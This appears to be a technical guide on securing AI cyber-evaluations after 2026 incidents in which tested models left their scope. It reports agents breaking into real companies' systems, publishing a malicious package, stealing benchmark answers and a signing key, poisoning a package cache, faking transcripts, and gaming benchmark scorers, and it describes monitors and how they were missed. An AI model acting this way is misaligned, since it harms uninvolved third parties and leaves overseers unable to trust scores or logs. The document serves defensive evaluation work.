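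Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this is a poor estimate of how often a connected model will attack outsiders. The total may include runs that couldn't reach the internet, and Anthropic hasn't said how many had a working connection.

| Model | What went wrong in the test | What the model did outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its own target unreachable, and the command for giving up failed | Entered a third party's machine, collected credentials and read one person's information |
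| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It couldn't find the flag, and the fictional company shared a name with a real one | Took data from the real company and, in one run, deleted a user's account |
| Mythos 5 | The scenario mentioned a software package that didn't exist in the public registry | Published a malicious package under that name, then entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application |

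The Mythos 5 run lasted almost 1,900 actions, and the model spent most of them trying to open the accounts it needed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before the registry removed it, less than an hour after publication. All 15 apparently belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them, and one of them leaked the credentials that the model then used.

In three of the four incidents, the model turned to outside systems after it lost its target or failed to find the flag on it. A test that breaks or can't be solved is therefore much more dangerous with live internet access. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that each task has a solution.

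A reliable way for the model to give up also helps. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but an error in Anthropic's software prevented it. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run and offered a penalty-free way to stop, the model stopped every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

### Fictional names that match real ones

In a sealed environment, a fictional company can have almost any web address, because only the evaluator's own DNS server answers the agent's queries. If the environment is connected to the internet, the same address may lead to a real company.

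This happened to two developers in Irregular's tests. Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target without finding the flag. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the fictional company and found a real company with a nearly identical name, whose application was online. In OpenAI's case, the fictional target's name matched a real domain. The model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found and used credentials to operate it.

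Evaluators can prevent these collisions with reserved domain names. Since 1999, internet standards have set aside the endings .test, .example, .invalid and .localhost, so nobody can register a public domain under them. ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, reserved .internal for private networks in 2024. If a fictional company's address is payroll.example, a query that reaches the public internet won't find a real site.

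A reserved address doesn't make the company's name unique. An agent could still search the web for the name and find a business that uses it, as Opus 4.7 did when it looked beyond its target. Evaluators should also check that no real business uses an invented company name, and repeat the check when they reuse a test in case one has since adopted it.

Reserved domain endings also make a test look less realistic. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that evaluators commonly add realistic details to measure what a model could do in practice. An evaluator who wants an ordinary-looking address can register one and keep renewing it so that no stranger can own it.

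An unowned name can be just as dangerous. The package in the Mythos 5 incident had no owner in the public registry, so the model could claim its name. The evaluator could have prevented this by reserving the name or by having the fictional company use only a private registry.

The research model's target had strangers' machines at neighbouring network addresses, and the model mistook them for other contestants' targets. Better names would not have helped, but putting the target on a private network would have ensured that no strangers' machines were at neighbouring addresses.

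### Why "you have no internet access" is a claim, not a control

In all four incidents, Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it had no internet access. Such a statement has no effect on the network. If it is true, it only saves the agent some failed attempts to connect, but if it is false, the agent has a reason to believe that every real system it finds is part of the exercise.

The models did reason this way. The research model examined its surroundings at length and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. Mythos 5 treated security companies' scanners as actors in the scenario. Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the output of each action from the incident individually, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised only about 1% as real.

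In July, Anthropic mostly blamed the setup and wrote that the models had believed their targets were simulated. It withdrew this explanation in September. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue, and had been willing to cause harm to finish the task.

Two other cases support the later view. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack anything it could reach from the exercise. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, but the model still believed its victims were simulated. A false statement about the network can make the problem worse, but models can exceed the scope of an exercise without one.

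Anthropic also tested whether better information would have changed Mythos 5's behaviour. Researchers replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, and added hints that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model continued at about the same rate. When they added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative. An honest description of the environment can therefore help, provided it is unambiguous.

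### What scope instructions can do

None of the four prompts in Irregular's tests stated which systems were in scope or limited where the model could look for the flag.

AISI's prompt went further by naming the networks that the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they were not. However, it didn't explain how they could use the internet, which AISI considers a possible cause of the incident. A list of targets is not enough guidance if the agent can also open accounts, write to strangers and publish software.

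Anthropic says prompts should now state the targets and the permitted actions, as well as the systems that are off limits. For an exercise like AISI's, the evaluator might write: "Attack only the machines listed here. Install software only from the supplied collection. Do not create accounts, contact anyone or send data to other systems. If a listed machine stops responding, end the task and report the fault." The last sentence covers the situation that preceded two of Anthropic's four incidents.

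In Anthropic's replays, researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, then counted how often Mythos 5 stopped. The results suggest that such instructions work, but only for a short time.

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the model's next action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
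| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The runs in the incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so an instruction given at the start could be more than a thousand turns old by the time it matters. The evaluator's software could repeat the scope at every turn, but even the most recent reminder failed one time in ten.

Opus 4.7 responded more to explicit prohibitions. In unmodified replays, it acted against the real company about 69% of the time. A record showing that the company's web address was years old made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining cases involved reading rather than tampering. A firm note from the operator reduced the rate to zero. These figures come from short replays of a few moments in one run, so they are better evidence of which kinds of instruction help than of how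 reliably they would work in a new test.

### Whether newer models make access safer

An open internet connection would matter less if models respected the limits of a test. Anthropic examined whether they do by testing eight of its models in simulations of parts of the summer's incidents. An AI auditor simulated the models' surroundings.

In one scenario, the model got a capture-the-flag task that it could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person, planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system. Another scenario used ordinary programming tasks that the model couldn't finish without probing or crossing its sandbox boundary.

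| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag task | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The capture-the-flag figures for Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 come from 150 runs. Anthropic's two newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasises, but they took severely harmful actions more often than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Attempts to leave the sandbox declined more consistently. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to make such attempts, although its figures show a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6.

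Another scenario was a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight models attacked the simulated company, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that reward cheating attacked it in 38% of runs.

None of these percentages predicts how often a model would attack outsiders in a live test. The auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often impossible tasks and unclear permissions arise in practice. When the newer models did something severely harmful, they always stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The rate might be lower in a convincing environment, but the models in the July incidents also called real systems simulated, so it might not be.

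Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox in the programming tasks, yet it took a severely harmful action in a third of the capture-the-flag runs. Good behaviour in one kind of test therefore gives an operator little reason to allow internet access in another. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) takes a compatible position, that evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

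### Where the evaluators stand now

In August, AISI began requiring staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It was already using detailed network controls in its other evaluations. It hasn't published a standard for sufficient justification. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on 23 October, confirms that open access is no longer standard in AISI's security tests.

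Anthropic's rules for outside partners, also from August, prohibit internet access by default and set a clearer condition for exceptions. If a partner wants to connect a test of an unreleased model to the internet, the two organisations must work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. This is hard to meet because an agent can send a message or publish a package in seconds. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it assesses outside testers' requests for access.

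Anthropic adopted a stricter rule for itself in October by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). A review of its evaluations and internal use had found Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic suspended access even though it judged the impact to be minimal. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) says the suspension covers all internal evaluations and will last until the company is confident that it can control its agents. Anthropic gave no date for restoring access.

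The October cases arose in tasks that involved finding information online, so a frozen collection of software would not have replaced the internet connection. Stored web pages could replace some live access, but evaluators can't use them to test how a model handles a site that changes, requires payment or presents a form it shouldn't submit. Evaluators could build imitation sites for those situations, though the tests would be somewhat less realistic.

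There is a strong case for denying live internet access by default in tests of hacking ability, because a sealed environment can supply most of what an attacker gets from the internet. An evaluator who wants an exception should have to name the page or service that a stored copy can't replace.

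## Protecting answers, task images and scores

Blocking internet access stops an agent from looking up published answers, but the answers may already be inside the environment, or the agent may be able to change how the environment records success. An operator also has to keep the answers secret and ensure that tasks run from the intended images and that scores reflect what the agent did. Any of these three protections can fail while the other two work.

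SWE-bench, which tests models on repairing bugs in real software projects, failed to keep its answers secret. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) reports that the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' version history, which included the official fixes. The model didn't need to tamper with a task image or the scorer. If it couldn't have solved those tasks by itself, its real score was about 61%, compared with the 81.4% claimed.

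Scores can be false even when the answers are secret and the images are genuine. SWE-bench runs its tests in a container that includes the agent's changes. The same study showed that an agent could make the benchmark record nearly every task as solved by adding a nine-line file, without fixing anything or seeing any answers.

If someone replaces a task's image with one that contains an easier target, a reported success is misleading even if the agent solved the task honestly and the scorer recorded the result correctly. The agent solved a different task from the one named in the report.

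### Why an answer store becomes a target

An answer store holds the solutions to many tasks, so a single break-in can help a cheating agent more than hours of work on one task. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents in the July breach inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to ExploitGym. This was easy to guess because Hugging Face hosts many AI datasets.

Hugging Face first said that the intruders had accessed "challenge solutions stored in five datasets", as quoted by Axios. In a later version, quoted by Schneier on Security, the company said only that the datasets' names and files "suggest a connection" to the two benchmarks' challenges and solutions. Descriptive names that help colleagues find a dataset also help intruders choose what to take.

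Hugging Face checked its container images and published packages and found them clean, so the answers were exposed without any known damage to the images. OpenAI reports that one agent encrypted a private 16-megabyte CyberGym archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. An operator can restore a damaged image from a backup but can't make a stolen answer secret again, so the safest response to such a theft is to retire the affected tasks.

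The agents could also obtain some answers without stealing them. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym's flags were calculated and could produce the right one for any of their tasks. Anyone who knows the rule and its inputs can calculate such a flag. An operator can prevent this by giving each attempt a random flag and storing the scoring copy outside the agent's environment.

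### Five ways to keep answers secret

*Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) classifies benchmarks by how much their authors share, from fully public datasets to closed ones, with intermediate options such as publishing the questions without the answers. Operators have five main options for protecting the answers, which they can combine.

| Method | What it prevents | Remaining weakness | What outsiders can check |
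|---|---|---|---|
| Private repository | Reading by strangers and web crawlers | A stolen credential or a break-in at the host | Nothing, unless invited |
| Access on request | Anonymous downloads | Approved users can leak copies | Everything, once approved |
| Encryption | Reading by anyone without the key | Theft of the key or of a decrypted copy | Everything, if given the key |
| Server-side scoring | Direct access by contestants and agents | A break-in at the server, or repeated guessing | Scores only |
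| Regular replacement | Long-term use of leaked answers | Theft of the current answers | Retired tasks, if published |

The Hugging Face breach showed that the security of a private repository depends on its host as well as the owner's settings. If the owners had encrypted their files and kept the keys elsewhere, the agents would have obtained only unreadable data.

A dataset can require visitors to request access and still check them very little. To open the files in s2e-lab's *untrusted-model-loading-data*, a dataset on Hugging Face, visitors must log in, accept its conditions and share their contact information, but they can see the list of files without doing so. These requirements keep out a simple web crawler, but perhaps not an agent with a stolen account. If the files contain answers, the owner should approve each request personally and choose file names that don't reveal anything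 about them.

Server-side scoring is the best protection against the agent being tested, and the server often needs less secret material than operators give it. For example, the server needs the vulnerable and patched programs to score a CyberGym submission, but not the reference crash file, so the operator can encrypt the reference files and store them offline. The patched program has to stay on the server, where the agent can't access it, because the agent could find the fix by comparing the two programs.

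This arrangement hides the answers from the agent, but the company that runs the model can still see the tasks. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that an evaluator who tests a model through its developer's interface sends every prompt to the developer in readable form. Even if the developer promises not to keep the prompts, they may accidentally leak into training data.

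Replacing tasks regularly limits how long a leak matters, but someone has to write and check the new ones. The new tasks may also be harder or easier than the old ones, which makes scores from different years hard to compare. Authors can keep some old tasks in each edition to measure the difference in difficulty, provided those tasks haven't leaked.

### Identifying an image by its content

Operators usually request a task image by a name and a tag, a readable label such as "latest" or "version-2". Anyone with permission to change the tag can point it to a different image, so two operators who use the same tag a month apart may run different software without knowing it.

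A cryptographic digest is a number calculated from a file's contents. The common SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 characters, for a file of any size. Changing one byte of the file produces a completely different digest, and there is no publicly known practical way to make a second file with the same digest as a given file.

In July 2026, an agent made OpenAI's package cache store an image of the agent's choosing under the name of a trusted CyberGym image. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload downloaded or ran the substitute, but a workload that requested the trusted image by name could have received it. Requesting the image by digest would have prevented this, because the container software recalculates the digest of what it receives and rejects anything that doesn't match.

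The operator has to get the digest from a source the agent can't change, such as a list signed by the benchmark author. If the list is in the same cache as the images, an intruder can replace both.

A matching digest also doesn't guarantee that an image is free of flaws. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes four agent benchmarks whose official versions let models cheat, either through version history left in the task images or by searching the web for solutions. An image with leaked history would still have contained the answers when requested by digest. The Laguna developers removed the history from the affected images and offered the fixes to the benchmarks' maintainers. A repaired image has a new digest, so a published score should state which digest was used.

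A reproducible build lets outsiders check what software a digest represents, because anyone who compiles the published source code gets an identical file and therefore the same digest. Trask and colleagues note that one honest person can expose a substitution by rebuilding the software and publishing the mismatch.

### Keeping the scorer out of the agent's reach

Weak separation between agent and scorer is common. In the study that described the SWE-bench trick, Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, an automated tool that looks for ways to get a high score without doing the tasks. It achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving a single task. It found 219 flaws, including scorers that shared an environment with the agent, answers supplied with the test, and scorers that trusted output the agent could alter.

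These results show what a determined cheat could do but don't measure how often models cheat. *BenchShield* (2026) gives some evidence of the frequency, drawn from more than 31,000 public agent runs on three benchmarks. It reports that 69% of the runs it adjudicated contained at least one episode of cheating, usually after the agent had done some legitimate work. The share among all runs may be lower if the adjudicated runs were more suspicious than average.

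Many of these flaws can be fixed. An extended version of BenchJack also repairs the flaws it finds. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, it reduced the share of tasks open to cheating from nearly 100% to under 10%. After at most three rounds of repair, BenchJack found no remaining flaws in WebArena and OSWorld. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026), which tests agents on machine-learning work, found that agents often tried to tamper with the scoring code. Locking that code eliminated the tampering and required little extra computation. The study measured leaks of test data separately, because an agent can still get full marks by copying an answer when the scoring code is locked.

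The safest arrangement is to score the submission after the agent has stopped, on a machine the agent never used. For a task like those in ExploitGym, the operator can start a fresh copy of the target from its digest, give it a new random flag and run only the submitted attack against it. Changes that the agent made to its original target or to its records then don't affect the score. The fresh copy also needs isolation, and the operator may need to allow several attempts because some genuine attacks work only part of the time.

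This method doesn't replace the AI that ExploitGym uses to check whether the agent exploited the intended flaw. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents wrongly believed that OpenAI's scorer made this check, and they put great effort into faking their records. This mistaken belief may have prevented false scores, since many agents already knew the right flag.

### Signed results and retained logs

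A scoring server can sign each result with a private key so that anyone with the matching public key can detect later changes. The signed record should include the digests of the image and the submission, the model's version, the time and the score. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate graphical interfaces, has rules for recording several of these details, along with the number of retries, in official runs on its hidden tasks.

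A team can run a test many times and publish only its best result. Trask and colleagues cite a finding that one leading laboratory tested 27 private versions of its model on a public leaderboard before publishing the top scorer. If the server signs and numbers every attempt, a missing one is easier to notice.

A signature shows that a record hasn't changed since the server signed it, but it doesn't show that the score was right. A server that accepted the false result from the nine-line file would have signed a perfect score. The agents also must not have access to the key, since in July they stole the package mirror's signing key.

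Reviewers can use logs to find errors that a signature can't reveal, provided the agent can't rewrite the logs. Some of OpenAI's agents realised that they could edit the logs in their containers, but that the authoritative copy was elsewhere. They then found a way to make a transcript show one command while the container ran another. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of such faking in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all of it in small and obvious tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs, but Wijk and colleagues give specific examples of altered output. Operators should therefore keep a record, made outside the agent's container, of what the target received and compare it with the transcript.

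Retained logs are useful only if someone reads them. For *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, language models reviewed every run, and people checked each reported case of cheating against the agent's commands. The researchers released the audit data, including 11 borderline cases they decided not to count, so others can examine and dispute their decisions. Researchers may have to release less data from a security benchmark, since its logs can contain working attacks.

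### What published tasks cost

Publishing tasks lets outsiders check them, but models can also learn those tasks during training. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, measured how this affects scores by training small models on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. With ten copies or fewer, scores stayed near those of models trained without the test, but at about 100 copies they jumped close to the maximum. The advantage disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorised the solutions without becoming better at mathematics.

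The largest of these models had 344 million parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) used a model with about 7 billion parameters. Adding three copies of six benchmarks to its later training raised its average score from 42.5% to 53.3%. Its score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 21.7% to 40%.

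Leaks also affect commercial models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. It advises benchmark authors to password-protect published datasets, and developers to filter out pages that carry a canary string, a unique marker that identifies test material.

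Overlap between test questions and training data doesn't always change scores much. *IronLLM* (2026) reports that most of its model's benchmark scores changed by no more than 2.5 points after the developers removed the overlapping questions. However, the developers were checking their own model, and a search for overlaps can miss reworded questions.

An agent with web access can use a published answer it never saw in training, so filtering training data does not prevent contamination during search. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three forms: search results that reveal the benchmark's name, pages that reveal the question's context, and pages that contain both question and answer.

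### What secret tasks cost

The harm from secrecy is harder to measure, because outsiders can't count the errors in a test they can't see. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured it directly. The best available evidence is the number of errors that reviewers have found in open tests.

For example, Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used public scoring program gave the mathematics test's own reference solutions only about 70%. They worked with its developers to raise this to 100%. Before the fix, a perfect model would have lost about 30 points, nearly three times the average gain from the leaked benchmarks in the 7-billion-parameter experiment. The figures come from different tests, so they don't show that secrecy is worse than leakage, but an undetected scoring error can be as serious as a leak.

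OpenAI audited 138 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, chosen because one of its models often failed them, and found serious flaws in 59.4%. That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the benchmark. Experts had reviewed every task before the benchmark's release, so a private review by a benchmark's creators does not guarantee that a secret test is sound.

Even when a benchmark is closed, developers can try many model versions on it and disclose only favourable results, as *LLM Olympiad* (2026) observes. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) says that benchmark creators may also collude with model developers, which outsiders would find harder to detect in a test they can't inspect.

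### Combining secrecy with outside checks

Some benchmarks publish one set of tasks and hide another. *GUIGuard-Bench* does this and requires the two scores to be reported separately. Outsiders can check the public tasks and the scoring code, and a much higher score on the public tasks than on the hidden ones may indicate a leak. They still have to trust that the hidden tasks are equally sound. Wang and colleagues made CyberGym's task data public, and the full dataset is a 236-gigabyte download, so outsiders can rerun the test even though some related files were private.

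Trask and colleagues hide the tasks from the model's developer and the model from the evaluator by using a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts. The enclave signs a digest of its software, and both sides check it before sending anything. The team used this method to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private safety prompts, and they put the computing overhead at under 5%. Both sides still have to trust that the chip manufacturer and the cloud company won't collude. The method also doesn't let the public inspect the tasks, and the trial didn't include agents attacking live machines.

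Benchmark authors can publish a digest of the whole hidden task set before testing begins. When they retire and release the tasks, anyone can recalculate the digest and confirm that the authors changed nothing after seeing the results. Authors shouldn't publish a separate digest for each short answer, because an agent could calculate the digests of all 10,000 four-digit codes and find the match almost instantly. If they need separate digests, they can add a long random value to each answer before hashing it and reveal those values with the tasks.

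## Testing, monitoring and shutting down an environment

A configuration file records what an operator intended, but the running environment may behave differently. Anthropic and its partner Irregular both thought Irregular's tests were offline, and according to Anthropic, neither knew about the open connection until the July search of old runs. Someone could have found it in minutes by trying to load a web page from inside the sandbox.

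### Before the first run

*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) recommends that evaluators list every tool, credential and outbound path in an environment and test the paths before a run. For a small service like the university contest, this might take an afternoon.

The tester can start by scanning every port over both IPv4 and IPv6 from a phone on a mobile network. No port should respond. A laptop on the university VPN is unsuitable for this step because the allowlist admits it. From inside the VPN, the tester then sends a harmless job with no key, with an expired key and with any key printed in the software's documentation. The service should refuse all of these but accept a job with a valid key. If it refuses that job too, it may be down.

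For the inside test, the operator starts a sandbox with the same settings that submitted code will get. From there, the tester tries to contact a server that the operator owns elsewhere on the internet, both directly and through every permitted service. The tester should check the server's log as well as the error message in the sandbox, because a request can get out even if no reply comes back. The tester should also try to reach the internal database, the administration pages and the address that supplies cloud credentials.

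Simple tests like these find connections left open by mistake, but they rarely find unknown flaws. After OpenAI rebuilt its package mirror, three attempts to reach outside addresses failed, yet agents got through two days later. To look for such flaws, Anthropic asks outside evaluators to have the model under test analyse the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape. People supervise the attempt closely. The sandbox has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second sandbox. Anthropic recommends testing at length, because an evaluation with thousands of runs gives a model many more chances to find a flaw than a short rehearsal does.

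The AI Security Institute used several recent models to look for weaknesses in a copy of its own cloud systems, and every model found something worth fixing. The copy had the same alarms as the real systems, and one basic commercial alerting product flagged none of the agents' activity. Operators should therefore test their alarms too, by deliberately making a forbidden connection and checking whether the alarm reaches anyone.

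A successful test can soon be out of date. OpenAI warns that several seemingly unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can combine to open a gap. Evaluations also run on tight schedules. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company's evaluations usually involve at least thousands of simulations and take about 48 to 72 hours. People under that pressure will skip a manual checklist, so these checks are best built into the program that launches the evaluation, which can block the launch if any check fails.

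### Why solvability is a security matter

If a task has no solution within an agent's scope, the agent can complete it only by going outside that scope, and a persistent agent may spend hours looking for a way to do so.

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model solved in OpenAI's tests. These 198 make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Running time may explain part of the difference, because agents tend to work longest on tasks they can't finish, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they could reason for longer.

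Some of the 198 tasks may be very hard rather than impossible. Wijk and colleagues note that it isn't always easy to determine whether an attacker can exploit a given flaw. No number of failed attempts proves that a task is impossible. ExploitGym's method for validating attacks, which Wang and colleagues describe as reliable, can confirm that a task is solvable only after someone has produced a working attack.

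A faulty setup can also make a sound task impossible. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that required files from Google Drive, but the agent had no internet access and tried to break through the package mirror to get them. In AISI's July exercise, a misconfigured prompt led agents in some runs to believe they could succeed only by going out of scope. Such faults are probably common. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments in April, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems that included broken tasks and misconfiguration.

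The most direct check is to run a known solution from the agent's starting position, with the same permissions, software and time limit. In a long evaluation, the operator should repeat the check while agents are working, because a target can fail partway through. One of Anthropic's incidents began when a target shut down automatically after 24 hours.

Dropping every task that has no known solution would remove the ones most likely to reveal a new level of ability. The operator could instead run these tasks as a separate group, with shorter time limits, no shared services and a way for agents to give up without penalty. Solvable tasks still need containment, because some of AISI's agents went out of scope even though they had the instructions they needed.

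### Watching a run against its declared scope

A precise scope makes monitoring easier because the operator can list the expected activity and investigate everything else. For the university contest, the settings already chosen determine most of that list.

| Signal | Normal | Reason for an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound connections from submitted code | None | Any attempt |
| Runs in progress | Up to 24 | More than 24 |
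| Machine time per day | Up to 40 hours | More than 40 hours |
| Source of submissions | The VPN's 16 addresses | Any other address |
| Administrator logins | Two named accounts | Any other account |

Security tests are harder to monitor because the agents are supposed to attack something. Irregular reports that existing monitoring products and most classifiers flag the majority of its models' legitimate actions. A monitor that is given the test's scope can classify an action partly by its destination. For example, password guessing is part of the test on the assigned target but a reason to stop the run on any other machine.

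Network records don't show why an agent did something, so some developers also monitor transcripts. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic later found that its live monitors reliably caught the kinds of behaviour seen in its incidents. A separate set of monitors, which review a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident but caught the others. OpenAI is adding tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate run has a reason to touch. Any use of a decoy, such as a fake administrator password, is a strong sign of trouble.

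Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026), in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, simulated how much monitoring adds to other controls. Outside incidents occurred in 2.5% of simulated runs with weak controls, 1.9% with strong network isolation alone and 1.1% with strong monitoring alone. Strengthening isolation, monitoring, credentials and authorisation together reduced the figure to 0.3%. The researchers chose the inputs themselves, so these figures don't estimate real frequencies. Monitoring also reduced incidents more than isolation did partly because, in their model, it affects two of the five steps to an incident and isolation affects only one. The simulation reasonably illustrates why controls work better together, but operators can't use it to decide which to buy first.

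### How long three organisations took to notice

The incidents of summer 2026 allow a rough comparison of detection times.

| Organisation | Start | Detection | Delay | What led to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | About 3 days | An alert about unusual data transfers |
| OpenAI | 8 July | 19 July | 11 days | An alert about unusual account activity |
| Anthropic | April | 24 July | About 3 months | A search of old transcripts |

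Once alerted, AISI responded fastest. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines. The alert was partly luck. AISI had no monitoring designed for the evaluation, but its general security monitoring detected one agent sending data through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. An agent that did the same harm over an ordinary connection might have gone undetected for longer.

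OpenAI had several earlier warnings. Around 26 May, according to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the package mirror to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. After the mirror failed in early July, responders found that agents had taken it over, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand the significance of the messages. Security evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the eleven days in the table began the next morning. A rule for responding to warnings would have helped OpenAI more than additional sensors.

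Anthropic's delay had a different cause. Before the summer, it monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It found the April case in a search prompted by OpenAI's announcement. In August, it found the fourth incident, which had happened about seven months earlier, in January.

Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. If six runs in a large collection are harmful and a reviewer reads a random 1% of the collection, the chance of seeing at least one is about 6%. Reading 10% raises it to only 47%. Samples are useful for judging the general quality of a test, but an operator who wants to find a few serious failures has to screen every run.

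### Rare failures in large evaluations

Anthropic's July review found six affected runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. A team that runs a test a hundred times would probably not see a failure this rare. The chance of at least one failure in *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance of failure in each run. If *p* is 1 in 23,500, that chance is about 4% for 1,000 runs, 35% for 10,000 and 99% for 100,000.

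The formula wrongly assumes that every run carries the same risk. Four of the six affected runs came from a single scenario, the one whose fictional company shared a name with a real one. The risk would be much higher for someone who repeated that scenario and much lower for someone who ran only sealed tests. In AISI's exercise, where agents had internet access on purpose, 10 of 122 runs were affected, or about 1 in 12.

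The count of six runs is also a minimum. Anthropic later found the January incident, which brings the known total to seven, and a search can find only incidents that appear in the records searched. Irregular reports a rate of fewer than 1 incident in 10,000 advanced simulations. If the true rate were close to that limit, 10,000 runs would have about a 63% chance of at least one incident.

The incidents in Irregular's tests usually happened late in a run, often after hundreds of turns. Limiting the length of runs would prevent some of them, but it would also hide what a model can achieve with more time. An evaluator could let a run continue past a set point only if an automatic check finds that the target still works and that all activity has stayed within scope.

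### False alarms and the cost of monitoring

When failures are rare, even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose six of 141,006 runs are harmful, and a monitor catches all six but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would raise about 1,410 false alarms. At ten minutes each, these would take a person 235 hours to review. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% would cut this to about 24 hours.

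Developers reduce the work by screening in stages. In Anthropic's wider search, the initial scan still left 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to examine. At one minute each, people would have needed more than 75 working years to review them. That search through old records was intentionally broad, so a monitor with a declared scope should flag far fewer transcripts. Smaller operators can reduce the work further by relying on network rules, which cost little to run, and having a model read only the transcripts of runs that break one.

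Reviewers who see many false alarms also come to expect the next one to be false. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed real faults in training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use too long. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Operators can also require a written reason for each dismissal and have a second person check some of the dismissals.

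Wrongly pausing a contest run wastes at most ten minutes of machine time, and the operator can start it again. But if an agent has got out, letting the run continue can harm someone who never agreed to take part. It therefore makes sense to pause first and investigate afterwards, unless the interruption itself would be dangerous or very expensive.

### Who can stop a run

OpenAI's most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Paged staff can also end the experiment, and the company is working on a system that ends it automatically if nobody responds.

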